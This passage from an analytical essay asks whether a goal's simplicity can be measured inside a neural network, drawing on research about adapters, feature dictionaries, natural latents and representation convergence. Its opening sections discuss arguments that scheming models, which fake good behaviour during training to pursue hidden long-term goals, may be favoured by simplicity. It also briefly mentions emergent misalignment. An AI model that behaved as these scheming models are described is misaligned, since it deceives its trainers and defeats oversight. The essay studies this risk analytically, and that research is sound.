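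Hubinger uses this picture to argue that deceptive models are simple. Such a model has some long-term goal of its own and behaves well in training only as a means to it. Its weights don't need to specify what the trainers want, because the model can work that out from its world model while it runs. If he is right, a network can use a concept that it computes when needed, without storing it in finished form. An inventory of stored concepts would leave out such concepts, and a pointer to one would have to include instructions for computing it.

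Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on the pointer picture. He asks why a complicated concept should be harder to point at than a simple one. "Pleasure" may be easier to represent than "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, but once a network represents both, "go for that" looks equally short for either.

One possible answer is that the network keeps its concepts in something like a database, with the simple ones near the front. In Carlsmith's illustration, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and is the 15th entry, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and is entry 125,355. Written in binary, those positions have 4 and 17 digits, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes only 13 more bits than pointing to pleasure, though representing it takes almost 10,000 more parameters. Even this small difference assumes a particular storage system. It also assumes that concepts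 with fewer parameters take fewer bits to look up, and Carlsmith doesn't find a reason why they should.

He also questions whether the objective is the only part that differs. A model that fakes good behaviour has to reason about when to cooperate and when to stop, and this reasoning may need its own parameters.

Still, he thinks the number of bits needed to point to a goal is probably the best basis for an argument from simplicity to scheming. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on whichever takes the fewest bits to point to. He imagines the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goals that would motivate scheming among the first 100. Writing 12,634 in binary takes 14 digits, while numbers up to 100 take at most 7, so pointing to one of those scheming goals would take at least 7 fewer bits.

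### Carlsmith's two estimates

Carlsmith estimates a rough upper bound on the number of parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters has at least 10,000 concepts of that complexity and uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent them. Dividing 10¹⁰ parameters by 10⁴ concepts gives about a million parameters per concept. He considers this conservative, noting that an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the figure would fall to 20,000.

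Neither the 1% nor the 10,000 was measured, and the division gives an average, so a particular concept could take more parameters. But a million parameters is only a millionth of the model. A goal that doesn't refer to honesty would save even less, because a model that deals with people has to understand honesty anyway.

His upper limit on the number of parameters needed for pointing is far lower. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could become goals, or about 10¹⁵. Each could have its own 50-bit address, so a reasonably efficient code would use no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has an address of about average length, and the model uses one parameter per bit, then pointing to it takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the goal that needs the fewest. That is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters. The estimate of 2⁵⁰ concepts is extremely generous,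 at a thousand times the number of parameters. With a million concepts, the addresses would need only 20 bits.

This second estimate treats a goal as a single concept, but a goal like "Be honest with the user unless it would put someone in danger" needs several pointers and some way to combine them. The 50 bits also specify only where the concept is in the network. Carlsmith regards the additional complexity of turning a represented concept into a motive as even harder to estimate, though he finds it plausible that the differences between goals are very small.

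How much such differences matter depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because simple algorithms free up parameters, fifty spare parameters in a trillion would add almost nothing to the reward. Each goal's complexity could then be well defined and still have almost no influence on which goal the network acquired.

By contrast, the rule P(x) = 2^(−L(x)) would make a goal that is 50 bits shorter 2⁵⁰ times as probable, which would be decisive. But the rule applies only if the code lengths reflect how likely training is to produce each goal, and nothing guarantees that addresses in an imagined database do. Even if they did, a very slight difference in fit to the training data would outweigh 50 bits, just as it can outweigh a difference in λ.

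### A code built from learned features

A feature dictionary can replace the imagined database with a real list. Researchers can make one by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity by adding together a few entries from a long list. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and some correspond to things a person would recognise. The code below is an invented example of how such a list might be used to measure goals.

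Suppose the dictionary has 65,536 features. Since this is 2¹⁶, one feature takes 16 bits to name. Three features take 48 bits if the order matters. It doesn't matter here, and three features can be put in 6 orders, so the code can save log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits:

log₂ C(65,536, 3) ≈ 45 bits,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose that a second dictionary of the same size, extracted from the same network, splits the same concept into 12 narrower features, such as coins seen from the left and coins close to a wall. Naming those 12 takes about 163 bits. A goal may also need a coefficient to weight each feature, and the table includes 8 bits for each coefficient.

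| Features in the goal | Bits to name them | Bits with 8-bit coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 45 | 69 |
| 5 | 73 | 113 |
| 12 | 163 | 259 |

The second dictionary makes the description of the same goal in the same network 118 bits longer, before counting coefficients. This can change which goal is simplest. A rival goal that uses five features in both dictionaries takes 73 bits, so the first goal is simpler than the rival in the first dictionary but more complex in the second. The ranking therefore depends on the dictionary, and whether dictionaries agree is an empirical question.

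Ties are a problem even with a single dictionary. If the corridor agent has one feature for coins and one for the right-hand end, both goals take 16 bits to specify. The rule L(x) = −log₂ P(x) would break the tie by giving shorter names to features that are active more often. But someone has to decide which situations to count the activity in, and that decision could change which goal comes out simpler. The coin feature would get a short name if the corridor had many coins, and the right-hand-end feature would get one if the agent spent most of its time there.

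The code also leaves out part of what makes something a goal. It names the coin feature, and one more bit could distinguish seeking coins from avoiding them, but we still couldn't tell from this how much the network would have to change for that feature to govern its behavior.

### Counting the parameters that training has to change

An adaptation measure includes this last factor because it is based on actual training. Researchers train the network until it reaches a chosen score and record how large a change was needed. They find one such measure, intrinsic dimension, by confining training to a random slice of parameter space and looking for the smallest number of dimensions in which the network can still reach the score. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) connect their work in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* to studies of intrinsic dimension by Li and colleagues (2018) and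 Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020).

Another measure is the rank of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers train while the original ones stay fixed. LoRA, the most widely used kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The adapter's rank r is the number of independent directions in which it can change that matrix, and it uses r(d + k) parameters for a matrix with d rows and k columns. Rank is a coarse measure in large models, because even an adapter of rank 1 has about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

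Morris and colleagues went much lower with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random. All of these stay fixed, and training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to v_u. Every layer can share the same coefficients, so when u = 1 the whole update can be a single number.

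Morris and colleagues applied this to a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 7.6 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. With 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. The size of the improvement is unclear because they give the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain is clearer on harder tests. On MATH-500, training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 78.2%. Across six tests, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the average improvement from full training.

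A pretrained network might likewise need a few dozen trained parameters to adopt a goal. The count would depend on the network, as the proposal requires. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score, and that Qwen models needed roughly a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, which would have left less to add.

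The number of parameters needed to learn a task also depends on the training method, so it has no single value until someone specifies the method. With reinforcement learning, training 120 parameters brought the model to 95% on GSM8K, but training the same number to imitate worked solutions brought it only to 84%. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that worked solutions contain many irrelevant details, which the model can't distinguish from the relevant ones. Reinforcement learning provides much less information. If the model makes four attempts at a problem and each is marked right or wrong, the marks carry at most 4 bits.

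*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of adapter on ten models. It scored their answers both with sampling, where the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, and with greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable word. For a Qwen2.5 model without instruction training, training 16 parameters raised the GSM8K score by 14.8 points from 64.9% with sampling, but by only 0.7 points from 88.0% with greedy decoding. Reaching a target of 79% would therefore take 16 parameters with sampling and none with greedy decoding. Much of the improvement here may have come from the model more consistently giving answers it could already find.

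They were mainly interested in finding the coefficients with Bayesian optimisation instead of gradients. This method tries a complete setting, records its score and uses all the scores so far to choose the next setting. On a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with two trained parameters, it scored 27.3 points higher than the gradient method on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Both methods used the same fixed matrices, though only Bayesian optimisation could train directly on the greedy score. On many other models, the two methods scored about the same. A failure to reach the target with two parameters may therefore mean only that the search was poor, so every measured parameter count is an upper limit on the true one.

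A parameter also doesn't hold a fixed amount of information. Thirteen parameters take 208 bits at 16 bits each and 416 at 32. Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers gave better results in very small updates, even after accounting for their larger size. Their count of 13 parameters also excludes the fixed matrices and the code that applies the update, both of which are needed to interpret the 13 numbers.

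### The shortest program that reaches a target score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count everything in bits. The hypothesis in their title holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training merely brings it to the surface. To make this precise, they define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task given a model is then

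C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ },

where θ is the model's parameters and δ is the target score. This is conditional complexity with two changes. The program has to do well on average over many inputs, where K(x | y) requires it to output one particular string, and it can fall short of perfection.

Like K, this quantity is uncomputable, so they search for short programs, whose lengths give upper bounds on it. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples and the code to train on them, and others the weights of an adapter. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. A measure based only on trained parameters would therefore have missed the shortest programs that change what a model does.

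Some of the programs were very short. Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, while none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without a program. A smaller Olmo3 improved from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of English-to-French translation with a program of 3,992 bits. Reaching a model's highest possible score could take a far longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6 gigabytes.

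A task therefore has a curve of program lengths and scores, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't single out one point on it because they see no principled way to choose. The curves for two goals could cross. For example, getting an agent to head for the coin in 80% of levels might take a shorter program than getting it to head for the right-hand end that often, but at 99% the coin might take the longer program.

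The measure also still depends on the choice of machine. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the length of its libraries. They prove a version of the invariance theorem for task complexity, but it has the same weakness as the original. Their scripts range from 2,080 to 8,376 bits, so the script must make up at least about half of the 4,358-bit program. The difference between the longest and shortest scripts is over a hundred times the 50 bits that Carlsmith allows for the difference between two pointers. If two goals use the same script, its length cancels, but a comparison between a goal taught by prompt and one taught by adapter would mostly reflect the difference between their scripts.

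The number of bits needed also depends on the network's stage of training. For the pretrained Olmo3 with 7 billion parameters, reaching the best GSM8K score took a program of about 5 million bits. After the developers trained the network further, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Part of the drop may be because the developers included GSM8K's training problems in that later stage. An interpreter measuring goals this way would have to say which stage of the network to start from, since a network that already pursued a goal would need nothing added.

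### From tasks to goals

Morris et al. and Kulkarni et al. measured performance in mathematics, and Vergara-Browne et al. added translation and instruction following. None of them measured how much it takes for a pretrained network to adopt a goal. Instruction following comes closest, but the test checks whether answers meet certain verifiable requirements, which a model could meet for many reasons.

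Their methods could be adapted to the corridor. Suppose someone trains an agent until it can recognise coins, judge its position and move about, without favouring any destination. They then make two copies and train one to reach the coin and the other to reach the right-hand end, in levels where the coin is somewhere else. Each copy gets one trainable parameter at first, then two, four and so on, until it pursues its goal in 90% of new levels. If the first copy needs 4 parameters and the second needs 16, reaching the coin is the simpler goal for this network by this measure. The method doesn't require anyone to write either goal in a language, and the count includes the parameters needed to make the concept guide the agent's actions.

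A different set of random matrices or a better search might reduce the 16 to 2, so the experimenter would have to repeat the comparison with several sets of matrices and several search methods. Everything else about the two training runs would have to match, including the kind of feedback, the scoring and the target.

A score also reflects only what the agent does in the levels that count towards it. The first copy might reach 90% by heading for anything yellow. Then 4 would be the number of parameters needed for that goal, and the number needed for pursuing coins would remain unknown. Levels with yellow gems would expose this substitute goal, but the experimenter has to think of each possible substitute in advance. An update can also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure, as in emergent misalignment, where training a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated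 ones.

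## Whether different networks would agree: the natural abstraction hypothesis

Each measure described so far gives the length of a goal's description in one network's terms, and the same goal might have a different length in another network's terms. If the two lengths were always close, the choice of network would hardly matter. They might well be close if different learners in the same world came to use the same concepts. A goal that one network can describe with a single concept would then be about as easy to describe in the concepts of any other.

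The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that learners converge in this way. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes these abstractions as compact summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motions of its many molecules. Such a summary counts as natural if a wide variety of learners would arrive at it. The philosopher David Lewis used "natural" differently, for properties that mark real similarities between things whether or not anyone notices them.

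*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the natural abstraction hypothesis from the redundant information hypothesis, which is a particular mathematical description of what natural abstractions are. One could accept that learners converge on similar abstractions but reject this description, or accept it as a definition but doubt that real learners converge on anything that meets it.

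### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most developed version of the mathematics. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Their models agree on the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, which might come from different places or times. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent infers but doesn't observe. Their latents may be completely different.

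Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂, or in symbols

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which requires that either set of observations is enough by itself to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the states of the two regions are almost independent.

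If Bob's latent satisfies mediation, as the theorem assumes, and Alice's latent is natural, then Bob's latent determines hers, whatever else his model contains. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Alice's latent is still a function of each. If her latent could take two different values, X₁ would sometimes give one while X₂ gave the other. Redundancy rules that out, so her latent can take only one value.

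Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially explains everything the two have in common. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

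These results assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they agree on how to divide the observations into those two parts, and that each agent's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value when computed from either part and the parts are independent given that quantity. Real observations seldom meet this standard, so the approximate version of the theorem is the useful one.

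Approximate redundancy allows some uncertainty to remain. If each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent on average, and Bob's latent fails to mediate by at most ε_med bits, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(Λ_A | Λ_B) is the average uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias, or probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They consider the median of the first batch, which simply records the side that came up more often. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

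### The bias of a coin as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a die's bias is approximately a natural latent between the first 500 and the last 500 of 1,000 rolls, though they don't calculate how closely. The calculation is easier for a coin. Given the coin's bias p, the two halves of 1,000 flips are independent, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The share of heads in either half estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/500), which is at most about 0.022. Either half alone is therefore enough to estimate the bias closely, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

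The theorem measures the error in bits, however, and no number of flips can determine every digit of an exact bias. Suppose Alice rounds the bias to the nearest tenth. Her latent then has eleven possible values, and before any flips she would need about 3.4 bits to specify one. After seeing one half of the flips, she would still need about 0.46 bits on average, mostly because some coins have a bias close to a rounding boundary such as 0.45. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, then by the theorem someone who knows it would need at most 0.92 more bits on average to specify Alice's. With 100 times as many flips, the standard error would be a tenth as large and the bound would fall to about 0.09 bits.

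Rounding also weakens mediation. If we know only that the bias is between 0.35 and 0.45, the first half of the flips still helps a little in predicting the second. Finer rounding reduces this effect but makes the rounded bias harder to recover from one half. With more flips, Alice can round more finely without making redundancy worse, which is why the best examples of natural latents are quantities like temperature, which are estimated from an enormous number of molecules.

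### From translation to description length

If two networks' concepts translate easily, this limits the constant in the invariance theorem, because the interpreter between two languages made of learned concepts is a kind of bilingual dictionary. Suppose that replacing a concept's name in one network's language with a definition in the other's adds at most t bits, in either direction. A goal g that mentions m concepts then satisfies

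|L_A(g) − L_B(g)| ≤ m · t,

where L_A and L_B are its lengths in the two languages. If each of two goals mentions one concept, and one goal is shorter by more than 2t bits in the first language, it is also shorter in the second. The two corridor languages failed this test. Each goal's length changed by 5 bits between them, while the gap between the goals was also 5 bits, well short of the 10 needed to guarantee the same order. If translation had added at most 1 bit, the gap could not have fallen below 3.

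But the theorem about natural latents doesn't bound t. It guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but it doesn't limit the length of that function's description. Bob's latent might contain the same information as Alice's rounded bias but with the eleven values in a scrambled order, which is Müller's renaming trick applied within a single concept. Neither agent would then have any uncertainty about the other's latent. But there are 11!, or about 40 million, ways to match the values, and specifying one takes about 25 bits. For a concept with 1,000 values, it takes about 8,500 bits.

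Trained networks probably don't scramble their concepts so thoroughly, because storing similar temperatures in unrelated ways would make that information harder to use. But this is a further assumption about how networks learn, and the bound on description length depends on it.

The uncertainty that remains in the approximate theorem means that a goal and its translation will sometimes call for different actions. If Alice wants coins whose bias rounds to 0.6, an agent working from Bob's nearest equivalent will sometimes keep a coin that she would reject. But 0.92 bits of uncertainty about a concept's value doesn't make the goal 0.92 bits longer, because a goal mentions the concept without giving its current value. A goal could therefore have nearly the same length in two networks and still require different things in unusual cases.

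### Shared concepts with different costs

The dictionary argument works for languages that describe a goal by combining concepts. It doesn't apply to the training prior or to the number of parameters that training must change, because appending a dictionary to a network can't make it as ready to seek coins as another network.

Suppose two agents both track coins and positions perfectly. Earlier training gave the first agent circuits that steer it towards objects, and it needs 4 trained parameters to adopt the goal of reaching the coin and 16 to adopt the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The second agent learned to steer by position, and it needs 16 for the coin and 4 for the right-hand end. The agents have the same concepts, and translating between them requires nothing extra, but the goal that is simpler for one agent is more complex for the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about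 concepts, so it does not apply to this difference.

*Natural Latents* doesn't establish that real learners use natural latents. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that several key claims of Wentworth's research programme lacked theoretical support, and they doubted that its theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether many systems learn the same abstractions. The paper has since supplied a theorem that allows for approximation, but Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that real systems converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the observations, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part of the observations contains, so a system that has to work even when it loses some of its inputs should tend to track it too.

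Both pressures seem plausible for a neural network, but neither is strong enough to rule out other outcomes. A network with spare capacity can keep a larger summary than it needs, and one that always receives all its inputs gains little from favoring redundant information. We therefore need experiments to find out how far trained networks converge.

### Evidence from large pretrained models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between pieces of data in increasingly similar ways. They conjectured that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Much of the evidence came from a test of neighbour overlap on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, the test finds the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly.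 It does the same for the captions with a language model and counts how many of the ten match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one such pair of models, or between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Similarity scores between models can rise with model size even if the larger models are no more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons. Wider networks get higher scores by chance on some measures, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recorded the best score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

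Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of global similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart they are.

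In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that the important difference, at any scale, is between relations and distances. They compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items by the shortest possible set of links. The models' trees also overlapped more as the models grew, which suggested agreement beyond local neighbourhoods, but the trend flattened when the shared links had to have similar lengths. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that most of this overlap is local, since about 88% of the links shared by two trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

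Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for shuffled captions can itself remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. With only three sizes in that family, neither figure is strong evidence of a trend. But when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the correction didn't change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

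Adding more items makes the test harder. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with photographs of other cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with others that mention the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

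Part of the fall occurs because comparing a fixed number of neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection. The ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of a thousand items but a tiny fraction of 15 million, and both Koepke and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found that overlap stays stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words. Even then, on one measure that ranks all the similarities between images, agreement remained at 51–58% of the level found between vision models.

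Comparisons between networks of the same kind are more encouraging for measuring the length of a goal. Six language models from different families ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues found that the neighbour overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items. Over the same range, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Two agents trained on the same levels might therefore agree well about which situations are alike, even if an agent that reads text descriptions of the levels would not agree with them.

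None of these experiments measures description length directly. Two models may both represent two pictures of a coin as similar without having equally short codes for "coin". The experiments also used models trained on images and text, so they don't show whether agents that learn by trial and error converge to the same extent.

### Evidence from feature dictionaries

A code built from learned features depends on which features are on the list, so the more direct test is whether the lists agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made this test as easy as possible to pass by using the same network throughout. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed that set the starting weights differed.

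Paulo and Belrose then paired the features in the two lists so that the total similarity between partners was as high as possible. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the network's activity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by either direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the features met this standard. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical list appeared in none of the other eight. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with lists of 131,000 features, two autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared 30%.

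Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One list had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a good explanation of it could accurately predict when it was active. Its partner in the other list responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. As in the invented feature code, the description of a goal that referred to those country names could be much longer with one list than with the other, even though both lists describe the same network.

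Agreement also depended on the method. Autoencoders with an older design (ReLU with a penalty on total activity) agreed more than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries of features reduced it. Better tools might therefore produce more stable dictionaries.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, investigated whether any dictionary of features could be canonical, meaning that it is unique and complete and its features do not break down into smaller ones. By combining features from dictionaries of different sizes, they showed that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and found that features in a large dictionary often split into combinations of features from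 a smaller one. They recommend that researchers either look for other ways to find canonical units or choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Choosing the size is sensible for many uses, but here it would let the interpreter affect which goal counts as simplest.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder that learns only to reconstruct that data cannot reliably separate them. The coin and the right-hand end always occurred together in CoinRun's training levels, so a dictionary made from the agent's activity in those levels might contain one feature for both. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" would then have the same description. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere could separate them, but the interpreter would have to think of doing so.

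### Shared subspaces with different lists

Someone who believes in convergence can reply that feature lists are the wrong thing to compare, because two networks might represent the same information in a common subspace (a set of directions closed under addition and scaling) but divide it into features differently. Two maps of a city can likewise show the same streets with their grid lines at different angles.

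Shi and colleagues give a clear example using linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Stretching or mixing those numbers doesn't change the output if the final layer undoes the change, so the data can't determine which version a network learns. They compared 48 pairs of networks at each of several sample sizes. After ordinary gradient descent, no pair met the set standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. But with at least 4,096 training examples, the networks reliably shared a subspace, so a linear calculation could extract the same quantities from either network in a pair.

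Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, made the distances agree as well. Large networks are usually trained with some such penalty, so they may agree more than networks do in the simplest case. But Shi and colleagues' predictions held up less well for networks that classify images. For example, they expected networks trained without weight decay to disagree often about neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed.

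A shared subspace supports the claim that networks learn the same information, but it is weaker evidence that a concept's description length is similar in each network. Suppose the subspace has ten dimensions. A concept that is one feature in the first network's list may be a mixture of ten in the second's. At 8 bits per coefficient, the mixture adds 80 bits, while naming a single feature took only 16 bits in the earlier example.

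One could avoid this by ignoring the lists and using only the subspace. But then every direction in the subspace is equally simple, so if the coin and the right-hand end are both directions in it, the code can't rank them. Ranking them would require something more, such as a preferred set of axes or a measure of how strongly the network represents each direction. Those properties differed between training runs in Shi and colleagues' linear networks. A structure that networks share more fully may therefore be less useful for determining which of two goals is simpler.

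### Agreement with human concepts

Networks could also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to. Wentworth and Lorell think human concepts are part of the same convergence. They note that young children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests the children already had most of the concept. They also note that researchers find many features in neural networks that people can interpret.

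Language models are a weak test of this idea because they learn from human writing. If they divide the world into dogs, cars and murders, they may have taken those categories from the text. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect broad agreement between vision and language models. An agent that learns only by playing a game has no human text to take categories from.

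*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that models represent the same thing, and warns against mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. Suppose a hundred agents train on levels where the coin always lies beside the wall at the right-hand end. They might all develop one internal feature that responds to the coin, the wall or the right-hand end, and "go there" might be the simplest goal for each of them. Their internal languages would agree perfectly, but an interpreter who asked which of the three they wanted would be using distinctions that none of the agents had needed to make.

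## The objection that the arbitrary choice has only been moved

An interpreter who takes the language from the network does not need to choose a universal Turing machine, but must still choose what to measure in the network. A sceptic can object that this choice is just as arbitrary. Some parts of this objection are much stronger than others.

### Whether "simple" means more than "probable"

The rule L(x) = −log₂ P(x) gives the shortest codes to the most probable functions, so by this rule every network favours simple functions. If a network favoured irregular functions, those functions would be simple in its language. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. He imagines a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so its code takes about 1 bit. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more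 bits, about 8 if only four people fit the description. The longer claim is less "simple" only in that it needs more evidence. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, assumes that explanations that are simple by some independent standard are also more probable. That assumption could be false, but trivial simplicity makes it true by definition.

Sterkenburg extends the point to every computable method of prediction. Each corresponds to some code, so each has some simplicity bias. Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which gives more weight to shorter programs, isn't an independent standard. For any computable method, one can build a universal machine that runs only that method within a set limit on computation, and the method then counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg adds that Solomonoff's predictor has equivalent definitions that don't mention short programs,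 so it's unclear what a preference for simplicity contributes to its success.

Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, which caps P(f) at roughly 2^(−K(f)), is "fairly vacuous", though he stresses that he hasn't studied the result in depth. His reasoning is that anyone who already has the distribution can give short names to the functions that fill most of parameter space, which makes "probable" and "easy to describe" the same property. This works for any distribution, so we learn little from the bound about a particular one. Carlsmith notes that Chris Mingard, who has applied the bound to neural networks, considers it non-trivial, but he doesn't yet see why.

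The bound is weak enough to hold even for a learner that gives every function the same probability. The seven-input networks described earlier can compute 2^128 functions. If each has a probability of 2^(−128), the bound implies only that no function has a complexity much above 128 bits, which is true of any list of 128 binary digits. The bound does prevent an easily described distribution from giving a high probability to one particular irregular function, but it doesn't imply that simple functions are common.

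Showing that requires experiments, and experiments have shown it. In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) report that the functions most common among random networks had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and that other complexity measures gave similar results. Lempel–Ziv complexity is calculated only from a function's outputs, without using the network, so the most common functions could have turned out to be complex. Also, if the preference for simplicity were trivial, every network would have it equally, but Teney and colleagues weakened it by changing the activation function. Carlsmith, too, regards the Lempel–Ziv results as more substantive than the bound.

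Sterkenburg accepts that this finding is interesting and possibly significant, but denies that it connects networks to simplicity as such. It shows that one kind of bias resembles one popular compression method. Whether that bias suits a problem depends on the data, so he thinks the match "can only be a starting point".

The Lempel–Ziv measure also depends on a convention, the order in which a function's outputs are listed. In the usual counting order, the 128 outputs of the function "the first input is on" are 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compress very well. In a shuffled order, they look much like coin tosses, though the function's probability under random parameters hasn't changed. The match between the measure and this probability therefore holds for an order that people find natural, and would disappear for most others.

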